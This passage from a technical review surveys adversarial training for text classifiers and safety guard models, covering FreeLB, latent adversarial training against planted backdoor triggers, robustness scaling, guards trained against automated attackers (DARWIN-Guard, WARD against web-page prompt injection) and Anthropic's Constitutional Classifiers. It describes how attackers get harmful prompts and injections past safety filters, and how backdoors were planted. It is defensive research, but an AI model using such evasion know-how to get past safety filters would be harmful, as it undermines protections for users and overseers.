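Here $I_t$ is the set of changes that the search can reach in $t$ steps without exceeding the total budget. FreeLB trains on every point the search visits, not only the worst one. With $K = 3$, training takes about three times as much computation as usual, so the "free" in the name refers only to the gradients for the weights.

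FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not security. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, it raised a small model's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and a larger model's from 88.5 to 88.8. One possible reason accuracy rose on text, but not on photographs, is that real text contains only the embeddings of actual words, so a language model loses little by becoming less sensitive to the points between them.

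Methods that need less computation can sometimes do as well. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry on logical reasoning in which FreeLB and a penalty on unstable predictions gave the same score, 57.53. The team then dropped FreeLB from its larger model because of the computation it required.

Zhu and colleagues call their attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no choice of words would produce. But a small budget rules out some changes that a writer can easily make. Suppose the embedding of "harmed" is (1.0, 0.2) and that of "helped" is (0.4, 0.9). They are about 0.92 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 cannot turn one into the other. Training within that budget therefore does not guarantee anything about how the classifier responds when someone swaps the two words.

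A June 2026 comparison suggests that this gap matters. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FreeLB as a baseline for Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They attacked the model with misspellings and synonyms on four general language tasks.

| Task | Ordinary text, undefended | Ordinary text, FreeLB | Attacked text, undefended | Attacked text, FreeLB |
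|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |

FreeLB raised accuracy on ordinary text in all four tasks. Under attack, it helped greatly in two tasks but did worse than the undefended model in the other two. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the small changes to embeddings in training and the whole-word changes in the attacks. Some of the figures look unreliable, because the undefended model did better on attacked HotpotQA questions than on ordinary ones, and an attack should not improve performance. Abouzaid and colleagues did not test FreeLB against attempts to get around a model's instructions and safety rules, so their comparison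 provides little evidence about safety filters.

### Perturbing a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation further into the model, to the output of one of its hidden layers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested it on the injury data. They divide the network into early layers $f$ and later layers $g$. In this notation, the usual min-max objective perturbs the input $x_i$, which in a language model means its embeddings:

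$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training perturbs what the early layers pass on to the later ones:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Attacking a hidden layer can expose a weakness that attacking the embeddings misses. Suppose a hidden unit outputs $h = \max(0,\, s-1)$, where $s$ is a sum computed from the embeddings, and the later layers give a passage an injury score of $2 - 30h$. For a certain injurious passage, $s$ is 0.5, so $h$ is 0 and the score is 2, which is correct because it is above zero. An attacker who can move $s$ by only 0.1 leaves $h$ at 0, so training on perturbed embeddings does not reveal the weakness. An attacker at the hidden layer can raise $h$ directly to 0.1, which lowers the score to −1 and makes the classifier miss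 the injury. Training against that attack reduces the model's dependence on $h$, which would also help with a differently worded passage that raises $s$ to 1.1.

Casper and colleagues use these perturbations as a substitute for failures that developers have not foreseen, although nobody expects real attackers to change the hidden layer directly. They reason that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than words or pixels do, so a small change there can have the same effect as a large change to the input. The method alters the classifier's activity during training, whereas the filters covered later take another model's activity as input.

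To test whether the method could remove unknown flaws, the researchers first planted some in DeBERTa-v3-large by training it on Redwood's original passages plus eight deliberately mislabelled ones, each repeated 250 times. They then continued training on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: worst-case changes to the embeddings, worst-case changes to the third of 24 hidden layers, or random changes to that layer. None of the three used Redwood's written attacks in training, so they could serve as a test.

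The researchers repeated the training with different budgets, tested models at several stages, and plotted each model's robustness against its performance on ordinary passages. For each method, they drew a curve through the models with the best trade-offs. The table shows how much larger the area under this curve was for latent training than for ordinary adversarial training. It also includes results from a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs.

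| Test | Extra improvement from latent training |
|---|---|
| Text, Redwood's written attacks | 1.1% |
| Text, planted mislabelled passages | 1.0% |
| Images, 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack | 68% |
| Images, planted flaws triggered by a patch | 68% |
| Images, planted flaws triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% |

The gains on text are small enough to need caution. Latent training did better mainly at the points on the curve where it balanced ordinary and robust performance most evenly. The researchers also tried perturbing several layers and chose one that gave good results, which could account for part of a 1% gain, since embedding training offers no such choice. Redwood's attacks were aimed at other classifiers, so the test doesn't measure how long a person would need to fool this one.

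The large image gains are partly due to a weak baseline, because ordinary adversarial training made most of the image models more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. In the text experiment, the two methods were more alike because the third hidden layer is close to the embeddings.

### When training strengthens a planted flaw

Casper and colleagues also planted flaws in the chatbot Llama-2-7B-chat by training it to respond to each of eight keywords with a particular string of nonsense. They then trained it further on examples without the keywords. Latent training removed the planted responses better than embedding training did on one of the two datasets they used, but worse on the other.

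With some settings and stopping times, further training with latent, embedding or random perturbations made the planted responses more likely than before. The researchers report this for the text generator, not for the injury classifier. They could detect it because they had planted the keywords themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger for a flaw could not run the same test.

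## Spam and harmfulness classifiers of many sizes

The injury classifier had 304 million parameters, and dmz suspected it was too small to learn much from the attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of size by attacking text classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They also measured how much compute attackers and defenders used, to find out which side gains more from extra compute.

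### Six tasks and two families of models

Most of the classifiers came from Pythia, a family of ten language models that differ in size but were trained on the same text. The rest came from Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family. Howe and colleagues replaced the part of each model that predicts the next word with one that chooses between two labels, and trained the modified model on 20,000 labelled examples of a task. The table gives the lowest clean accuracy they recorded for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

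| Task | Question | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the chatbot more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the chatbot more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

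The attacker's only allowed change is to add a short string of text to an input, usually ten tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end. A spam email is still spam with ten extra tokens after it, so the true label stays the same. The perturbation set is clearly defined, unlike that of the injury filter's attackers, but it is huge. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token additions.

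Three automated attacks search for added text that changes the classifier's label. The weakest tries random text, the second uses only the model's outputs, and the strongest uses the model's gradient. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified examples that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. The attacked examples include both spam and legitimate emails, so this rate mixes false negatives with false positives, although a spammer cares only about the false negatives.

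### Rounds of attack and retraining

In each round of adversarial training, a program attacks 200 training examples and adds the results to a pool. It then trains the classifier on 1,000 examples, drawn partly from the pool and partly from the original data. Attacked examples make up 20% of the first round and at most 80% of later ones. Once the pool is large enough to choose from, the program favours recent attacks and those with a high loss. The search for attacks also gets longer, from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 at the end, because short searches soon stop finding failures.

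A round takes more compute for a larger model, so Howe and colleagues trained the largest Pythia model for only 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. They adversarially trained Qwen2.5 classifiers only up to 7 billion parameters. After training, they tested each saved version on 500 clean and 500 attacked examples, usually with a 128-step search.

### How they counted compute

For a model with $N$ parameters that reads $D$ tokens, the standard estimates of the number of arithmetic operations are:

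$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2ND \qquad C_{\text{backward}} \approx 4ND \qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

Training needs both a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. The defender spends compute on training and on the searches that produce the attacked examples, while the attacker spends it on the search for one input.

To compare models of different sizes, Howe and colleagues often divide these amounts of compute by the compute used for pretraining, when the language model first learned from general text. Pretraining each Pythia model on 300 billion tokens took about $1.8 \times 10^{12} N$ operations. For example, an attack equivalent to 1,000 forward passes over a 300-token email would use $600{,}000\,N$ operations, or one three-millionth of the pretraining compute, whatever the size of the model. The number of pretraining tokens for each Qwen2.5 model is not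 public, so the shares for that family are based on estimates.

### Size without adversarial training

Larger classifiers were more robust on average, but not always. On film reviews, the strongest search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Model size made no visible difference on the word-length task.

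Chance explains some of this. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early post about the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers from versions of the same language model saved near the end of pretraining. The classifiers' robustness varied so much that the differences could be larger than the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes larger than the effect of a tenfold increase.

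In the Qwen2.5 family, size seemed to help on the harmlessness task but not on spam. The harmlessness result is hard to interpret because no model's clean accuracy on that task reached 75%, and random guessing would score about 50%. A classifier that reliably classified 20% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 60%, and two thirds of its correct answers would be due to chance. If it reliably classified 40%, it would score 70%, and about 43% of its correct answers would be due to chance.

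An attack can probably reverse a lucky guess more easily than an answer the model has good grounds for, so a larger classifier could look more robust simply because it guesses less often. To separate robustness from ability, Howe and colleagues count only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack, but these still include lucky guesses. Even a low attack success rate would mean little for a weak classifier. If attacks reversed only 10% of the correct answers from a classifier with 60% accuracy, its accuracy under attack would be 54%, barely better than chance.

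The harmlessness results are therefore weak evidence of how well a usable filter for harmful text would resist attack. The harmlessness task also involved comparing two conversations, whereas a filter has to judge a single message. The spam results are more trustworthy because every model was at least 98% accurate.

### Fewer examples but more compute

On several tasks, only five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on photographs usually lowers it. One plausible reason is that ordinary emails rarely end in a string of unrelated words, so a classifier loses little accuracy by learning to ignore such strings.

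Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total compute to reach the same robustness. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured both effects by reanalysing the project's public data on Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the results. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% under the 128-step search, with clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. On spam, the compute needed to reach this target grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, while the number of training examples fell as $N^{-0.42}$. A model ten times larger needed about four times the compute but 38% as many examples.

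| Task | Exponent for compute | 95% interval | Compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 4.0 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19–0.78 | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15–0.54 | 2.2 times |

All four exponents are below 1, so defence compute grew more slowly than pretraining compute as the models got larger. On spam, defence used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. However, the smaller models followed a different schedule, with more rounds and a slower increase in attack strength. Canale notes that this probably inflated their defence compute and made the exponents too low. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but the interval for their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the different schedules lowered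 the other exponents.

The best classifier size depends on whether the defender is limited more by compute or by examples of attacks. When a program generates the attacks, compute is the main limit, and a small classifier needs less of it to reach a given robustness. When people write the attacks, as Redwood's contractors did, examples are scarce, and a larger classifier makes better use of them.

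### How attack success grows with compute

Attackers got steady returns from longer searches, both before and after adversarial training. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the attacker's compute, the results roughly follow a straight line on this scale:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and $a$ is the slope. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by ten. A success rate of 1% would rise to about 9%, and another hundredfold increase would raise it to about 50%. Under this formula, further searching always raises the success rate.

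Adversarial training makes a given attack less effective. An attack using 0.0001% of pretraining compute fooled Pythia spam classifiers about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attackers also tended to gain less from extra compute against larger models, though this did not hold for every task and attack.

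Extra compute still helps attackers against much more capable systems. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that extra compute clearly improved attacks on a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

### Attacks that were not in the training

A deployed classifier will face attacks that its developers did not train it on. Howe and colleagues found that training against the gradient-guided search also protected models of every size against the weaker search that uses only outputs. Training against random text helped much less. It reduced the gradient-guided search's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less. The early post had instead reported that only larger models benefited. In Canale's analysis, no model trained on random text reached the 10% target, and the lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

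The models were less robust when the attack moved the added text away from the end of the input. When it inserted the text 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it put the text at the beginning, no model was reliably robust, although Howe and colleagues ran this compute-intensive test only once per model. They had suggested in the early post that a classifier might learn to ignore the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. That rule would explain these results, since it offers no protection against text at the beginning.

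*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found similar gaps in models that score text instead of labelling it. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded against one of the paper's models, which ranks search results.

| Training | Small random edits | An inserted unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 21.1% |
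| On small edits | 75.6% | 23.0% |
| On inserted sentences | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| On several attacks together | 80.8% | 0.3% |

Training on either attack alone did not protect against the other. Training on several attacks together helped against both, and the model ranked ordinary results slightly better than before. Attackers allowed up to 512 steps still succeeded four times out of five, but the average number of steps they needed rose from 122 to 273.

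### The offence-defence plot

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs on one input for a 2% chance of success. Each point comes from one saved version of a classifier:

1. They add up everything the defender has spent on adversarial training so far, which gives the position on the horizontal axis.
2. They attack the test examples and find the number of search steps at which 2% of the attacks have succeeded, interpolating between steps if necessary.
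3. They convert those steps into compute per example, which gives the position on the vertical axis.

Repeating this after each round gives a line for each model size. Both axes are logarithmic, so a line with slope $s$ means that the attacker's cost $A$ grows with the defender's spending $D$ as:

$$A \propto D^{\,s}$$

With a slope of 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. All the slopes on the spam task were below 1. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the attacker needs 1,000 units of compute per input to reach a 2% success rate. If the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs $2^{0.5}$ times as much, or about 1,414 units. An attacker that also doubles its compute has 2,000 units, so its success rate rises above 2%. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender must use four times as much, and to raise it tenfold, a hundred times as much.

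The slope doesn't show how much compute each side uses in total. Adam Gleave, a co-author, notes that the plot's two axes have very different scales, and that defence takes orders of magnitude more compute than attack (Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*). But the defender trains the model once for all attacks, whereas the attacker needs compute for each new input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who uses 1,000 units of compute per input needs about 50,000 for each one that gets through. The defender's compute is easier to justify for a filter that faces millions of attacks than for one that faces a few.

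Gleave's talk, based on earlier results, put the slope at about 1. The slopes in the later analysis were less favourable to defenders, especially when the attacker used a method that the classifier had not been trained on.

### Could larger models reverse the advantage?

Howe and colleagues argue that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because larger models take more compute to attack after adversarial training. If this trend continues as models grow, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. However, larger models also need more compute to reach the same robustness, so the compute needed to attack must rise faster than the compute needed to defend.

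Canale's spam results give a rough estimate of the model size at which one attack would take as much compute as the whole defence. The compute for a 128-step search grows in proportion to model size $N$, and the compute needed to resist it grows as $N^{0.60}$. The ratio of attack compute to defence compute therefore grows as $N^{0.40}$, or 2.5 times for each tenfold increase in size. If defence now takes 100 times as much compute as one attack, the two would be equal only for a model $100^{1/0.4}$, or 100,000, times larger, which means 260 trillion parameters when starting from 2.6 billion. This extrapolates far beyond the data behind the exponent, which cover only a 340-fold range of sizes.

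The exponent may also rise with model size. Canale found signs of this, although the evidence fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the exponent reached 1, making the model larger would no longer help the defender. A better training method could instead lower the exponent. Howe and colleagues suggest that perturbing hidden layers, as in latent adversarial training, might find useful training examples with less compute than their text search needs.

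Attackers can also choose a method that needs less compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to make Qwen2.5 chatbots give harmful answers to half of a set of requests. Between the models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute needed rose 20-fold for a gradient-guided search but only 2.8-fold for a simpler attack. The study tested chatbots, but the same could happen with classifiers. Greatly increasing the compute needed for one kind of search protects a classifier only if attackers have no other way to fool it with less compute.

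## Guard models trained against an automated attacker

A guard model is a safety classifier, usually built from a language model, that screens the inputs or outputs of another AI system. People who want a forbidden answer can reword their whole request, just as Redwood's contractors could rewrite a whole passage. If a program wrote the attacks instead of people, developers could attack the latest version of the guard in every round of training.

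In an early attempt that used no automated attacker, *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2023) trained a small classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, on dialogues that ended in random words. This lowered its average F1 score on unaltered text from 77.1 to 75.2 out of 100, but raised it from 52.6 to 74.2 on text with random words added. The paper also tested the classifier as a filter for the chatbot Vicuna, using optimised attacks that were not in the training data. These attacks succeeded 90.8% of the time without a filter, 67.0% with a version of the classifier trained without noise, and 40.0% with the best noise-trained version. That version's training noise most resembled the attacks, so it may mainly have learned to recognise such text.

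### A language model in place of PGD

Later projects use a second language model to rewrite prompts until the guard misjudges them. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, put this model inside the min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_\phi}\left[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

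The generator, a language model with parameters $\phi$, reads a prompt with label $y$ and writes a new version $\tilde{x}$. The expectation is the guard's average loss on these new versions. The KL term penalises the generator for drifting from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ and replaces the budget $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the reference model writes version A of a prompt 90% of the time and version B 10% of the time. The guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on A but only 0.1 on B. For a fixed guard, the best generator writes each version with a probability proportional to:

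$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x})}{p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})^{1/\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 1$, it writes A and B equally often. At $\beta = 0.5$, it writes B 90% of the time.

This objective does not define an exact set of allowed perturbations. The penalty depends on how likely the reference model is to write a text, not on what the text means. If the reference model would almost never write a certain text, the generator will rarely find it, although a person might. A low loss on generated prompts therefore does not guarantee a low loss on other prompts.

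Gradients also can't pass through the text to the generator, so Deng and colleagues have the generator write several versions of each prompt and compare the results. They then use direct preference optimisation to make the versions that fooled the guard more likely and the others less likely. If no version fools the guard, the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

Deng and colleagues prove that the guard and the attacker converge to an equilibrium for a suitable $\beta$, but the proof assumes that both can represent any probability distribution, which real networks cannot do. In practice, they add the misclassified rewrites to the training data and retrain the guard from scratch each round. The resulting guard, with half a billion parameters, beat larger ones by an average of about 10% on safety benchmarks in four languages.

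### Rewrites that lose their label

Rewriting a harmful prompt can easily make it harmless. Deng and colleagues give every rewrite the label of the original prompt, and they use separate instructions for safe and unsafe prompts to keep that label correct. But the objective rewards the generator for raising the guard's loss. If the generator turns a harmful prompt into a harmless one, a good guard might give "harmful" a probability of 0.01, and the loss against the original label would be 4.6. If the rewrite is still harmful and the guard gives "harmful" a probability of 0.30, the loss is only 1.2. The generator therefore gains more by making the label wrong than by finding a real weakness, and the guard then trains on the wrong label.

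In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple trained a guard with 300 million parameters on three public datasets. They then fine-tuned a larger model on examples that the guard found hard, leaving out the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, and had the larger model write 10,000 new examples for the guard. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model for raising the guard's loss. When they read the output, they found that the model was writing safe text under the label "unsafe" and unsafe text under the label "safe".

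The table shows results on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot. AUPR measures how well the guard's scores separate unsafe messages from safe ones across all thresholds.

| Training data for the guard | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus examples after one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
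| Plus examples after two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Training on examples from the fine-tuned generator improved the guard's ranking of messages but lowered its F1, which suggests that the old threshold no longer suited the guard. Reinforcement learning on the generator brought no further gain, and the second round made both measures clearly worse. According to the paper's abstract, adversarial training made the guard more effective, but the reported gains on other benchmarks came from using the generator without reinforcement learning.

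### DARWIN-Guard

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to check that each rewrite keeps its label. Its guard, DARWIN-Guard, published in July 2026, starts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an Alibaba guard with 8 billion parameters, and goes through 20 rounds of training.

In each round, an attacker program rewrites both harmful and harmless prompts to try to make the current guard mislabel them. It makes up to 20 attempts per prompt, stopping at the first success, and keeps the last rewrite if they all fail. The program uses the guard's responses to choose among rewriting strategies, from a pool that grows from 50 to 200. The attacker's language model itself does not learn. The checking model, which has 31 billion parameters, discards any rewrite that changes the task or its true label.

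The guard then trains on 500 examples: 25 harmful and 225 harmless rewrites, and the same numbers of unaltered prompts. The loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

The term with $\tilde{x}$ is the cross-entropy on rewritten prompts, which corrects the mistakes the attacker found. The term with $x$ is the cross-entropy on unaltered prompts, which preserves performance on ordinary requests. Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which weights the two terms equally, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014. Unlike TRADES, this loss does not compare the guard's predictions on the two versions of each prompt.

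The search stops as soon as the guard makes a mistake, so it does not look for the rewrite with the highest loss. It also finds fewer mistakes as the guard improves. If each rewrite independently had a 5% chance of fooling the guard, 20 attempts would succeed on 64% of prompts. At 1%, they would succeed on only 18%, or four or five of the 25 harmful prompts in a round. The guard would then already label most of the rewritten harmful prompts correctly.

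After training, DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public benchmarks. YuFeng-XGuard, the best of the other guards tested, averaged 89.0%, although it did better than DARWIN-Guard on one benchmark. The table compares DARWIN-Guard with its starting model and with versions trained against more limited attackers.

| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.7% |
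| One fixed set of attacks | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, but no feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

The fixed set of attacks came from the final attacker, which had 200 strategies. Replacing it with new attacks made against the current guard, also with 200 strategies, raised the result from 89.6% to 92.5%. This fits the earlier evidence that old attacks don't predict new ones well. The full method added another 2.5 points. The published settings list only one random seed, so chance could explain part of these differences.

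Qi and colleagues also tested the guard on kinds of attack they had kept out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guard and 26% against the final one. When training used a pool fixed at 50 strategies, the success rate fell only to 49%. Training on varied attacks therefore seems to help against unfamiliar ones, but about a quarter still succeeded, even though they did not adapt to the guard.

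### Why harmless prompts need rewriting

DARWIN-Guard allowed nearly 100% of prompts in six sets of ordinary questions, such as school science and arithmetic. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are a better test, because few guards should block ordinary questions. DARWIN-Guard allowed 97.6% of these prompts in XSTest but only 80.0% in JBB-Benign, compared with 94.0% and 59.0% for YuFeng-XGuard.

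Qi and colleagues measured how much the harmless training prompts contributed. PIQA, in the table, is a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Training | PIQA prompts passed | JBB-Benign prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts left unaltered | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

If the attacker rewrites only harmful prompts, every rewritten prompt in the training data is harmful. The guard can then lower its loss by flagging any prompt with an elaborate or unusual form, regardless of the request. In DARWIN-Guard's training data, 10% of rewritten prompts and 10% of unaltered prompts are harmful, so the guard cannot predict the label from the form alone.

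The PDF malware detectors that Evans described seem to have had a similar flaw. Developers of malware detectors can ignore disguised harmless programs, but honest users write long, playful or oddly structured prompts. A guard's training data therefore needs to include harmless examples of such prompts.

Both weakened versions caught more harmful prompts than the full method, but they also raised many more false alarms. Qi and colleagues suggest that these versions may simply have become more likely to flag any prompt. Comparing guards only by the share of harmful prompts they catch would therefore have favoured the weakened versions.

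### WARD and its two loops

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar training to a guard model with a narrower task, protecting web agents from prompt injection. Web agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites, and prompt injection is text planted on a page to redirect them. The guard, also called WARD, sees the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot. Cao and colleagues trained versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, first on about 177,000 labelled examples and then on a smaller set of attacks aimed at the guard itself.

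The last stage has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a language model gets up to five tries at an attack on each example and records what worked and what failed. A validator rejects attacks that have lost their malicious aim or are too weak to mislead an agent. In the outer loop, the guard trains by reinforcement learning on the attacks that fooled it. It earns a full point for getting both the label and the location of the planted text right, and half a point for the right label alone. The whole process runs three times on different pages.

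Unlike in Ilin and colleagues' system, reinforcement learning here trains the guard and does not change the attacker's weights. The attacker does not rewrite harmless pages in this stage. But the earlier training data includes harmless text inserted in the same kinds of places as the attacks, so an insertion alone is not evidence of an attack.

On unfamiliar websites, the last stage reduced the share of examples on which the attacker succeeded within ten tries from 28.75% to 5.62% for the smaller guard and from 21.88% to 3.12% for the larger one. This test used the same attacker as the training. Cao and colleagues also tried another team's attack method with a different language model, on 1,700 examples of tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Those attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD and 46% to 92% of the time against three other defences.

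In one test of 802 ordinary web tasks, the guards wrongly flagged about 0.25% of steps, or roughly 20 false alarms. Cao and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for the documents in the other team's test, so some of WARD's success there could come from flagging unfamiliar text too readily.

In one of WARD's failures, the planted content looked so much like a helpful feature of the page that the guard let it through. More training may not fix this kind of failure. Cao and colleagues expect that a guard strict enough to catch such cases would also flag more harmless pages.

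### Public prompts and new ones

The claims for DARWIN-Guard are based largely on public benchmarks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gives reason to doubt how much such benchmarks show. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the starting point for DARWIN-Guard, had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

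The two figures are not directly comparable, because 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A guard that flagged everything would have scored 93% on the new set. But this difference does not explain the drop, because Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice where new attacks are likely. But its results were stable mainly because they were poor on both sets. By the same calculation, it caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and misclassified a third of the harmless prompts.

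Young suspects that the guards had seen the public benchmarks in training, but acknowledges that this is unproven. The new prompts could also be harder, since Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to get through. Some labels are debatable too. One "harmful" example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which an honest employee might ask. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain a drop of 57 points.

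A guard model can score well on a benchmark and still stop almost none of the attacks from an attacker who adapts. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the unaltered harmful prompts in the HarmBench benchmark, but DARWIN's attacker got 99.7% of HarmBench prompts past it when allowed up to 60 attempts per prompt. DARWIN-Guard's average of 95.0% is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks. The 26% success rate for unfamiliar kinds of attack is better evidence, although the same team chose those attacks.

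### One attacker is not enough

Training against one automated attacker can leave a model vulnerable to another. Two earlier projects had trained chatbots in a loop with their own attackers. When Qi and colleagues tested four of the released chatbots with DARWIN's attacker, it succeeded between 92% and 100% of the time. DARWIN-Guard could have the same weakness, because it was also trained against a single attacker, though one with many strategies. There is better evidence that WARD resists other attackers, since it withstood another team's adaptive attacker.

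More rounds with the same attacker may not help much either. In *FORK* (2026), a guardrail and an attacker took turns updating, four times each. Most of the guardrail's improvement came early. After that, average attack success stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, and updated attackers still gained a little against the current guardrail. These figures come from 65 cases used in training, so they don't measure how the guardrail would perform on new cases. Even at a true equilibrium, like the one in Deng and colleagues' theorem, the attacker could still succeed often, because equilibrium means only that neither side could do better by changing alone.

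A stronger test of DARWIN-Guard would compare it with Qwen3Guard on unpublished prompts, half of them harmful, and let another team's attacker adapt to each guard. The prompts would have to stay private, because developers can train later guards on published ones.

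## Anthropic's filters: a changed loss without an inner attacker

Anthropic runs guard models called Constitutional Classifiers on live traffic to stop its Claude language models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor.

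Both methods get their robustness from varied synthetic training text and from people who attack each version before Anthropic builds the next. The successor also has a new loss, designed for text that arrives one token at a time. Neither method solves a min-max problem. During training, no program searches for the highest-loss input and, unlike in DARWIN, no attacker responds to the current guard's mistakes.

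### Training text from written rules

A "constitution" here is a list of rules in plain language that separate permitted from restricted content. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but restrict content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate, paraphrase or otherwise transform this text in ways that should keep its meaning, and therefore its label. Harmless requests from outside contractors help keep false alarms down.

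Sharma and colleagues also had a language model write new attacks for the training data. This resembles adversarial training in the looser sense, but the model based its attacks on descriptions of known techniques, not on the current classifier's mistakes.

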